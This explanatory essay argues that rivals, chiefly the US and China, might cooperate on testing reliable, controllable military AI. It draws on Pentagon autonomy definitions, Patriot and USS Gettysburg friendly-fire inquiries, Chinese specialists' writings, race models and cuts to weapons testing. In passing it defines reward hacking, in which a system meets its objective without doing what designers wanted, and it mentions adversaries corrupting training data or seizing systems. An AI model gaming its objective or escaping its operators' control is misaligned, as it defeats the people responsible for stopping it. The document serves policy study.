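# Reliable and controllable military AI as a basis for cooperation between rivals

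## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

Military AI is the use of machine learning and similar software by armed forces, in weapons and elsewhere. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, lists uses that include recruiting and promotion, surveillance and early warning, and fighting. Most of the political argument is about weapons, which governments have been wary of limiting. The United States does not support a ban on autonomous weapons, and its officials have said that it may have to build them if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A government that reasons this way sees a limit as a concession, because it would be giving up a weapon it might need and relying on a rival to do the same.

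One proposal for getting round this starts with practices that each military has its own reasons to want. Armed forces test weapons before issuing them, restrict what the weapons will attack, and make sure someone can call off an attack. They do this largely out of self-interest, since a weapon that fails, or keeps going after it should have stopped, can kill the people who launched it. If the American and Chinese armed forces both want this, they could compare definitions, exchange notes on testing and perhaps write some common rules, without either appearing to have given anything up. CNAS (2026) published a version of this case before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, arguing that the two sides could agree on measures against accidents "without putting unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation".

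The idea is some years older. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, wrote about it in a 2018 article for Defense One, *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*. She described how United Nations experts had once agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, but the great powers then fell out and states kept breaking the rules with impunity. She expected UN talks on autonomous weapons to struggle in the same way, and asked what realistic options remained.

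In 2019, Andrew Imbrie and Kania gave an early full answer in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They feared that militaries would rush to field unsafe or untested systems, and that these systems could interact unpredictably and cause unintended escalation. They proposed modest measures with both Russia and China to correct misperceptions, let each side see more of the other's policies and capabilities, and guard against accidental escalation. They acknowledged that such cooperation might also help a rival field better AI weapons sooner.

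In a shorter 2020 version of the argument, CSET set out the steps in order. Governments and experts would first agree on common definitions. Researchers would then review best practice together and collaborate on narrow topics, such as how to check the software of autonomous vehicles. Private experts, sometimes joined by officials, would take up concrete technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Discussion of testing methods would come next and could eventually extend to talks between the militaries. Governments would consider sharing safety research with a rival only if all this went well. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, suggests that common testing standards could help people judge whether a system tells military from civilian targets well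 enough, and learn how different governments weigh a false alarm against a missed target.

The steps start small because the parties do not trust each other, and CSET recommends engagement "especially, in the absence of trust". In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao accepts that managed competition can coexist with selective cooperation, but calls rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". Taken literally, that would mean a shared technical interest is not enough to sustain talks. The two positions may still be closer than they look, because Xiao also wants concrete measures and incremental adjustments, and small technical steps could be one way to rebuild trust.

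### Who picks the target

The American categories of weapon autonomy come from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as 3000.09. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Three terms in the 2023 glossary matter here.

- An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, after somebody has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it.
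- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** also selects its own targets, but its operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department treats it as a variety of autonomous weapon.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

Many writers describe the same differences by saying that a human is "out of", "on" or "in" the loop. The Congressional Research Service points out that the categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the department had dropped "human" from the phrase "human operator" in its earlier definition, but the glossary now defines an operator as a person.

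A loitering munition shows how the categories work. It is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target. A commander who expects enemy tanks in a valley might send one over it.

In semi-autonomous use, the drone searches the valley and its software marks a tank on the operator's screen. The drone does not attack until the operator selects that tank. It can then track the tank, time the dive and steer into it on its own, even if the radio link drops on the way down. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

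Under operator supervision, the attack instead goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The drone finds the tank, selects it and begins its attack while the operator watches, with perhaps a few seconds to abort. An operator who is distracted or misreads the display in effect allows the attack. A broken radio link also matters more, because the drone carries on unsupervised unless its designers have made it break off when it loses contact.

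Without supervision, the same drone is launched with a description of what to attack and where to look. It may strike a tank that no person has seen. Operating without a person involved makes the drone useful where an enemy jams radio links, but it also makes mistakes hard to catch. American policy still requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

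Real drones can be hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator in a supervising role, and the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. So the Altius could operate as an autonomous weapon but reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by standing procedure.

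Neither of those is easy for a rival to see from outside. For example, Libyan government forces used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in that country's civil war. A 2021 UN report described attacks without a data link between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Autonomy in the American sense also doesn't require recent AI. Israel's Harpy, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, arguably qualifies.

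Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends on what counts as a "specific target group". An operator can select a particular formation of tanks and leave a semi-autonomous drone to attack its members. A drone told to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator has not selected a group in the department's sense. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt them down one by one.

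### Reliable, robust and controllable

In NSPM-11, the White House also defines the qualities that the proposal is about. Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not meant for. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed", which for a weapon includes stopping it.

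The drone over the valley could have any one of these qualities without the others. It is reliable if it recognises tanks in clear summer weather, as its specification requires, but it may still lack robustness and mistake a snow-covered bus for a tank in January. A drone that often confuses trucks with tanks but always obeys an order to abort is controllable and unreliable. A reliable drone that cannot be recalled is arguably more worrying if the commander's information turns out to be wrong. Controllability also depends on how the drone is used, because an operator with no link to it cannot monitor or correct it.

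A military finds out which of these qualities a weapon has through testing and evaluation, the trials and analysis that show what a system does, how often it fails and under what conditions. Official texts often add "verification and validation". Roughly, verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that the system serves its purpose in use. The Department of Defense requires tests in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures.

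The failure that most worries the department is the unintended engagement, a use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that never fired would not meet this standard, because a reliable weapon must also hit its intended targets.

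A confidence-building measure, a term from diplomacy, is a step that lowers the risk of misreading or accident between rivals without changing their arsenals. Such measures are usually not legally binding. Examples include crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describe them as arrangements for sharing information and increasing transparency, and argue that they could be a model for managing the risks of military AI. By that standard, a good domestic practice is not yet a confidence-building measure if rivals don't know about it. For example, a military may improve its drones by testing them thoroughly, but the tests don't reassure a rival that never hears about them.

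### Three separate questions

Arguments about the proposal tend to slide between three questions:

1. Do militaries want these practices?
2. Does an agreement add anything to them?
3. Do they make the world safer?

The answers can differ. Two militaries might have fewer accidents because they test their drones carefully, even if they sign nothing. They might also sign a text on testing without changing what either one does.

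Whether militaries want the practices depends on motives, budgets and deadlines inside each country. On paper, the United States does. In the same memorandum, the White House demands reliable and controllable AI and seeks "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries, so it evidently does not see the demand as a favour to anyone. But a written requirement is weak evidence of what happens under pressure, and an American one is no evidence about China. Imbrie and Kania wrote that how sensitive different countries are to safety and reliability when they field weapons was beyond the scope of their brief and deserved further analysis. This is a large gap, because the case for starting from shared military interests depends on the answer.

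The more both militaries want well-tested weapons for their own reasons, the easier it is for them to sign an agreement on testing, and the less that agreement changes. Supporters think its added value would lie mainly in what each side learns about the other. CSET notes that militaries tend to assume the worst about each other's intentions and capabilities. A planner who knows nothing about a rival's testing has little reason to assume that it is any good. CNAS (2023) made a related point when it urged the United States and China to move beyond unilateral statements to shared measures. A sceptic can answer that a state able to hide how its drones select targets can also hide its test results.

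Making a weapon safer for its owner does not necessarily make the world safer. A drone that malfunctions less often is better for the soldiers near it, and probably for civilians near its targets on any given mission. But a commander may also be readier to use it, and it works just as well for a state that starts a war as for one that defends itself. Engineering alone will not settle which effect is larger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that, for nuclear risk in particular, psychology and the behaviour of organisations will do more than the technology itself to shape how people use AI and how that use affects the risk.

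## Why armed forces want AI weapons they can rely on and stop

When a weapon attacks the wrong target, it often hits the side that launched it, because that side's troops and aircraft are likely to be nearby. Imbrie and Kania left open how much different countries care about safety and reliability when they field weapons. Accidents provide part of the answer by showing how a failure harms the weapon's owner and how far the owner then goes to prevent another.

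Some of the most closely studied accidents involve the Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which would make it an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon" in current American terminology.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles for which the Army could accept a high risk of error. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews to leave the automatic mode off. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles. These missiles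 arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an interception.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

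The battery's computer had classified the Tornado partly by its flight path and partly by its failure to identify itself. Allied aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers an electronic challenge with a code. The Tornado's IFF had failed without its crew knowing, most likely because it lost power. The Patriot crew challenged the aircraft, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile killed both airmen, whom The Register (2004) named as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

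The British board found several ways the Tornado's crew might have been saved. Engineers had programmed the computer to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have narrowed the criteria to the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft nearby. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. American investigators found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

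After this, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters told them to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18.

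The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. An earlier account, Hawley's (2007) *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, differs in one claim, that the system had misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. In both accounts, the engagement was unintended. An Army board wanted the officer reprimanded for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

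The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, still judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. They made two such mistakes, which killed three people. If they had two million chances, the system was right 99.9999 per cent of the time. The error rate is far higher as a share of engagements, since Hawley (2007) counts only 11 by American units, two of them against friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent.

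After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission first. In Hawley's view, the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat. The United States had sent up to 40 Patriot units to stop missiles and could no longer rely on them, though luckily there were no more missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

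Other changes were less drastic. The British recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado crews get a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which meant new software, displays and training. The Army added checks before firing and began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley noted that this did not make the training much longer.

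The Army had also been warned. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that the Patriot misclassified targets, but that neither software upgrades nor training fully fixed the problem. In 1992 he had written an unpublished paper about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. The Army had strong reasons to want a Patriot that did not shoot at friendly aircraft, but for a decade they were not enough to make it fix the problem. An armed force may therefore have a strong interest in reliable weapons and still not take the care needed to get them.

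### The Gettysburg, 2024

The best-documented recent case happened in the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen. The cruiser fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier as they were coming in to land.

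According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two crew members saw the American missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived. The pilot of the second jet lit the afterburners, and the missile fired at it passed one or two plane lengths behind. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the cruiser had targeted a third jet without firing. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who should have halted the attack, didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

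Much of this resembles 2003. The cruiser's IFF equipment kept failing, and the people on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been out for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake.

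A person decided to fire in this case, and the investigators held the Gettysburg's captain responsible. The Navy replaced him in January 2025. The War Zone reports that it also spent more than $55 million correcting software in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other warships use, and started 15 training initiatives. The fleet had been fighting for over a year and had shot down its own jet before it found that the fault in how Aegis handled IFF also affected other types of ship.

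Such accidents have continued. In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The investigation was still open two days later (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The same day, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

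### Where AI differs from older automation

The failures above involved automated systems, the Patriot of 2003 and the Gettysburg's Aegis, rather than AI. The Patriot classified targets by criteria that engineers had written. To find out why it had mistaken a Tornado for a missile, the British board could compare the aircraft's flight with those criteria and conclude that they were too broad.

A neural network learns to classify from examples, and nobody writes down the criteria it ends up using. After a mistake, investigators may know the network's input and output but not why it produced that output. Engineers usually can't correct the mistake by tightening one rule, so they have to retrain the network and then check that it hasn't become worse at something else. An enemy can sometimes fool a network by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

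In other respects the older cases still apply. Hawley calls the Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably, and people make the same complaint about neural networks. Missing codes and a dead transponder would mislead an AI system too, though a good one might have recognised the Tornado anyway by weighing more kinds of evidence. Developers had similar hopes in 2007, when Hawley reported that they were pursuing AI, among other technical fixes, for the Patriot's classification errors, and that the basic problem remained. The shootings are therefore good evidence of the consequences of a failure, but weak evidence of how often an AI weapon will fail.

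### Wasted missions and unused weapons

A failure can be expensive even when it kills no one. The Patriot missile fired at the false track in April 2003 would have been wasted even if no aircraft had been there. A drone that dives into a decoy is lost, and the troops relying on it still have to face the tank. If they learn that this happens often, they may send two drones for every target or have someone check every image, and lose some of the speed or savings that justified the purchase.

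They may also decide not to use the drone at all. The Air Force's order in 2003 was an extreme example, because it restricted a weapon that had stopped every ballistic missile it was meant to stop. (The opposite error, trusting the machine too much, had contributed to the shootings.) A military planning to spend heavily on AI weapons therefore has a strong reason to care about reliability, because the money is wasted if commanders won't use them.

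But armed forces also have reasons to accept some mistakes. Two British airmen would probably have lived if the Patriot crew in Kuwait had waited, but the crew might have died if the symbol on their screen had been a real anti-radiation missile. An army wants its weapons to avoid hitting friendly forces and still fire in time, and the balance it chooses will depend on how dangerous the enemy is. Pressure to field a weapon quickly also pushes armies to accept mistakes.

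### Enemy interference and allied bases

An enemy can deliberately make a weapon fail. In June 2026 the White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Department of Defense 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to the defence secretary, Peter Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire against American and allied troops, and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

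American forces can fight far from home because other governments let them enter their territory, station troops there and fly over it. Gallego also argued that a government might withdraw that permission if an accident with an American weapon killed its soldiers or citizens. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, because the United States could then lose a base that the enemy had not attacked. He asked whether the department had assessed this possibility, and whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory.

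Gallego's argument was about American power, and he called troops and allies "invaluable American assets". The argument doesn't depend on trusting China or wanting arms control, so a hawk could accept all of it.

He did not give an example of an ally that closed a base over such an accident. The Tornado case, if anything, counts against his argument. Britain stayed in the war after an American weapon killed two British airmen, and the British board praised the US Army for its "excellent co-operation" with the inquiry. But Britain was already fighting alongside the Americans, and the dead were airmen on a combat mission. A government that only hosts American drones would probably find it harder to explain the deaths of its own civilians.

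### What Chinese specialists fear

The accidents with the most detailed public inquiries are American. For China, the closest thing to evidence is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study of what Chinese specialists write for each other. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

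Many of the authors had misgivings about using AI that soldiers cannot trust. They worried that it could hit civilians or China's own forces, and that losing control of it could start a war or make one worse. They also feared that it would perform badly in combat, partly because soldiers who distrust a system will use it poorly or not at all. Some doubted that people could fully control such systems.

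Several of their worries are about data. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI weapons. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles, and a weapon trained on them may behave differently in combat. Even a war might not solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label the data correctly afterwards. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military also still keeps some of its data on paper.

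The authors also expected enemies to interfere. An adversary could corrupt the training data, tamper with the algorithms or take over the system, and its owner might not notice. PLA-affiliated authors pointed to a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at a base in Nevada as a sign that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. Others worried that decoys and camouflage would fool Chinese sensors.

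The authors were frank about China's shortcomings in testing. Some complained of high costs and missing standards, and others pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Their proposals included common datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and dedicated sites for testing unmanned equipment. Bresnick says the US Department of Defense shares most of these doubts.

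The authors did not oppose AI weapons. They generally saw AI as a chance for China to catch up with the United States or overtake it, and believed that China was still behind. They wanted reliable weapons because unreliable ones might lose a war. The proposal depends on roughly this motive, but it gives them no particular reason to share what they learn with Americans.

The study's evidence comes from journal authors rather than the high command. Bresnick does not claim that they influence the PLA, and he notes that even those inside it may not know about its most advanced work or be free to discuss it. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such worries are among Chinese specialists. A researcher who writes that China needs better test facilities may do so partly in the hope of running one. But criticising the PLA can damage a career and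 censors can remove articles, so the published complaints may understate the private ones.

The articles are also at least four years old. Even if senior leaders are sincerely worried, that doesn't show what the PLA does before it issues a drone. The US Army, for example, had test results showing that the Patriot misclassified targets, but still sent it to war with the problem unsolved.

### Party control of the army

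Any government wants its forces to fight only when it tells them to. In China, this would be a reason to want controllable weapons even if weapons never malfunctioned. The PLA is the army of the Communist Party rather than of the Chinese state. Mao Zedong's rule was that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party, and the Party's constitution still requires its "absolute leadership" over the armed forces. The Party's leader normally chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and political commissars serve beside the military commanders in its units. These arrangements are meant to ensure that nobody in the army uses force without the Party's authority.

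A weapon that chooses its own targets fits badly into this system. Suppose a Chinese naval drone correctly identifies a foreign patrol boat during a crisis and sinks it, as its specification requires. The drone is reliable, but it may have started a fight that the leadership was trying to avoid. For the Party, that would be a little like a captain opening fire on his own initiative. Better testing alone would not solve the problem, because the leadership would want to decide when such drones may attack and to be able to call them off.

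However, the Party also has reasons to distrust people. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Leaders who worry about the loyalty of their officers might therefore welcome more autonomous weapons, which would not refuse orders, as long as the leaders themselves kept the power to launch and stop them. So the demand for absolute control gives China a reason to want weapons it can stop, but not necessarily a reason to have a junior operator watch each one and be free to intervene.

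This motive is an inference from Party doctrine and history. The worries about control that Bresnick reports are about escalation and danger to society, and they are not evidence that the Party's demand for control of the army has changed the design of any weapon. The motive may still be more durable than fear of accidents, because the Party insisted on controlling the army long before autonomous drones existed.

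## What competition does to testing and control

Armed forces would have reason to test AI weapons even without rivals, because they fear accidents, wasted money and weapons that nobody can call off. But competition can lead an army to want a weapon before it can finish the tests, even if it also wants the weapon to be reliable. The proposal for cooperation depends on how carefully armed forces still test their weapons under that pressure.

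### The price of waiting

A drone might recognise tanks well in summer trials, but its developers can't tell until January whether it will mistake snow-covered buses for tanks. Waiting for snow does little harm if nobody else is building such a drone. But if a rival has just issued one to its troops, the army may have to face it all winter without an equivalent. That disadvantage is immediate and easy to explain to a minister. The benefit of the winter trials comes later and is uncertain, because they may find nothing wrong, and if they do prevent an accident, nobody notices. An official who skips the trials gets credit for speed and may well have changed jobs before an accident happens.

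Rivalry also creates some pressure in the other direction, toward more robust weapons. A capable enemy will jam drones and put out decoys, so an army that expects to fight such an enemy needs more robust drones than one that expects to fight a militia. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the current directive on autonomous weapons, relies on a similar idea. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive's coming revision did not worry him much because he trusts the military to put reliability first.

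Armed forces in a hurry have nevertheless accepted heavy losses from their own equipment. During the Second World War, while the American military was rapidly modernising its aircraft, flying accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses this example in a mathematical model of when states deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely.

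### A model of the race

In the model, two states compete to be the first to deploy a weapon that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, can see the other's level, and moves up by chance over time. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Greater power improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster for both sides. At the top level of knowledge, deployment is completely safe.

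The disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers it by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 called enmity, and winning leaves it unchanged. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer the disaster, but they may risk it anyway.

Take two states that are level with each other at the middle stage. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning in the end, so waiting costs each of them *e*/2 on average. If one state deploys the cautious version now, it has a probability *p* of ending the race in that round, by victory or disaster, and so of avoiding the expected cost of waiting. This includes a probability *d* of disaster. Deploying early is worth it when *p* × *e*/2 is greater than *d*, which is the same as:

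*e* × *p* > 2*d*

In one of the paper's examples, *d* is 1 per cent, so the right-hand side is 0.02. If *p* is 12 per cent and losing is a tenth as bad as the disaster, the left-hand side is 0.012 and both states wait until they have mastered the technology. If losing is instead half as bad, the left-hand side is 0.06 and waiting is no longer stable. A state will accept more risk the more it fears losing and the better a half-understood weapon works.

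A state that has fallen behind runs a higher risk of disaster, 11 per cent in the same example, because it doesn't understand even the simple version well. It therefore doesn't deploy until *e* × *p* passes a second, higher threshold. Below that threshold, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard then starts deploying too. Above it, the laggard deploys straight away despite the risk, and catching up makes the race safer. The worst case is a bitter rival that is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners.

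The proof of this pattern holds only if the cautious version is quite safe, the riskier one is moderately dangerous, and technical progress is either slow enough or fast enough. Where the model allows several outcomes, the reported result is the least dangerous one, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one. The pattern also held with more than two states, and the results were largely similar when even the top level of knowledge carried some risk.

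The main model is about shared disasters, such as an accidental nuclear war, whereas friendly fire mostly harms the side that fired. Stafford and his colleagues therefore also studied a version in which the harm falls mainly on the state that deploys the weapon, and found the same pattern. In this version, a state no longer has to rush to pre-empt a rival's accident, but it still wants to win, and both states can end up worse off than if they had been able to commit themselves to more caution. So an army's fear of its own accidents does not guarantee that it will wait. An agreement could in principle help both sides, but it would have to restrain deployment, which is harder than sharing information about testing.

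The model assumes a race with a finishing line and a single prize, which fits some weapons better than others. It fits drones less well, because armies buy them year after year and can replace a bad batch. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a related model and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. By that logic, the pressure to cut corners should be weaker for a slightly better loitering munition than for a system that could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

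*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people playing a simplified race. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move, and their general appetite for risk did not explain the results by itself. Defence ministries have legal, military and budgetary concerns that the participants did not, but the participants behaved roughly as the model would predict for the side that is behind.

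### Speed and assurance in NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the memorandum on national-security AI that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is the clearest official statement of American priorities, and much of it is about speed. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Agencies must make the most advanced commercial models available to their staff "without delay" and had 120 days to update their purchasing procedures. The White House partly justifies this by saying that competitors kept developing autonomous technologies and used them with little regard for human oversight.

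The same memorandum requires every AI system that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, controllable and "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. Agencies must also prioritise research on these qualities. The memorandum gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national-security AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

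The two sets of orders don't contradict each other on paper. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum dropped its predecessor's layers of review before deployment and treats speed and safety as "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". A gate is a test that a system must pass before troops receive it. In a parallel process, testing continues while they use it. This makes sense for office software that its developers update every week, but it is much riskier for a weapon, which may kill someone before the tests find a fault.

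The memorandum also changes who does the testing. Under President Biden, a civilian standards body ran voluntary tests of advanced models, and the government pressed for shared international norms, according to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a contract term. That could make tests more relevant to combat but harder to discuss with China, since the new standard methods may be partly classified.

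### The independent test office

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The armed services develop and buy weapons, and the office checks whether tests show that the weapons work in realistic combat conditions. It reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a programme manager can't simply overrule it.

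On 27 May 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said he expected to save more than $300 million a year and that the office did redundant work that affected the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". Former senior defence officials agreed that the cuts could get systems into service faster, but warned that the Pentagon would lose an independent check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

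The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The cyber team fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and regained only one. The number of weapon programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although GAO found that several factors contributed.

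A letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives further details from the audit and puts the original number of civilian posts at 126. Staff said they had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They also had no access to the central store of test data for about two months because the contractor managing it had lost its role. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

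The gap is widest for the weapons that the Pentagon buys fastest. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for prototypes and quick purchases. GAO was concerned that the services might be using this route to avoid operational testing. This is roughly what one would expect, since the programmes under the most pressure to hurry have the most to gain from skipping an outside check.

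None of these figures is specific to AI weapons, and rivalry with China was not the only reason for the cuts. Hegseth's order was also meant to reduce bureaucracy and save money, and the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review. Testing can evidently be cut to save money as well as to keep up with a rival. The services still run their own tests, so less oversight does not necessarily mean that a given drone goes untested.

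### Money and a new command

While the test office shrank, the administration asked for far more money for autonomous warfare in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). (The Department of War is the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.) The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys autonomous systems, received $226 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. The same budget request would cut the independent test office's budget from $336 million to $112 million, about 0.2% of the amount requested for the autonomous warfare group.

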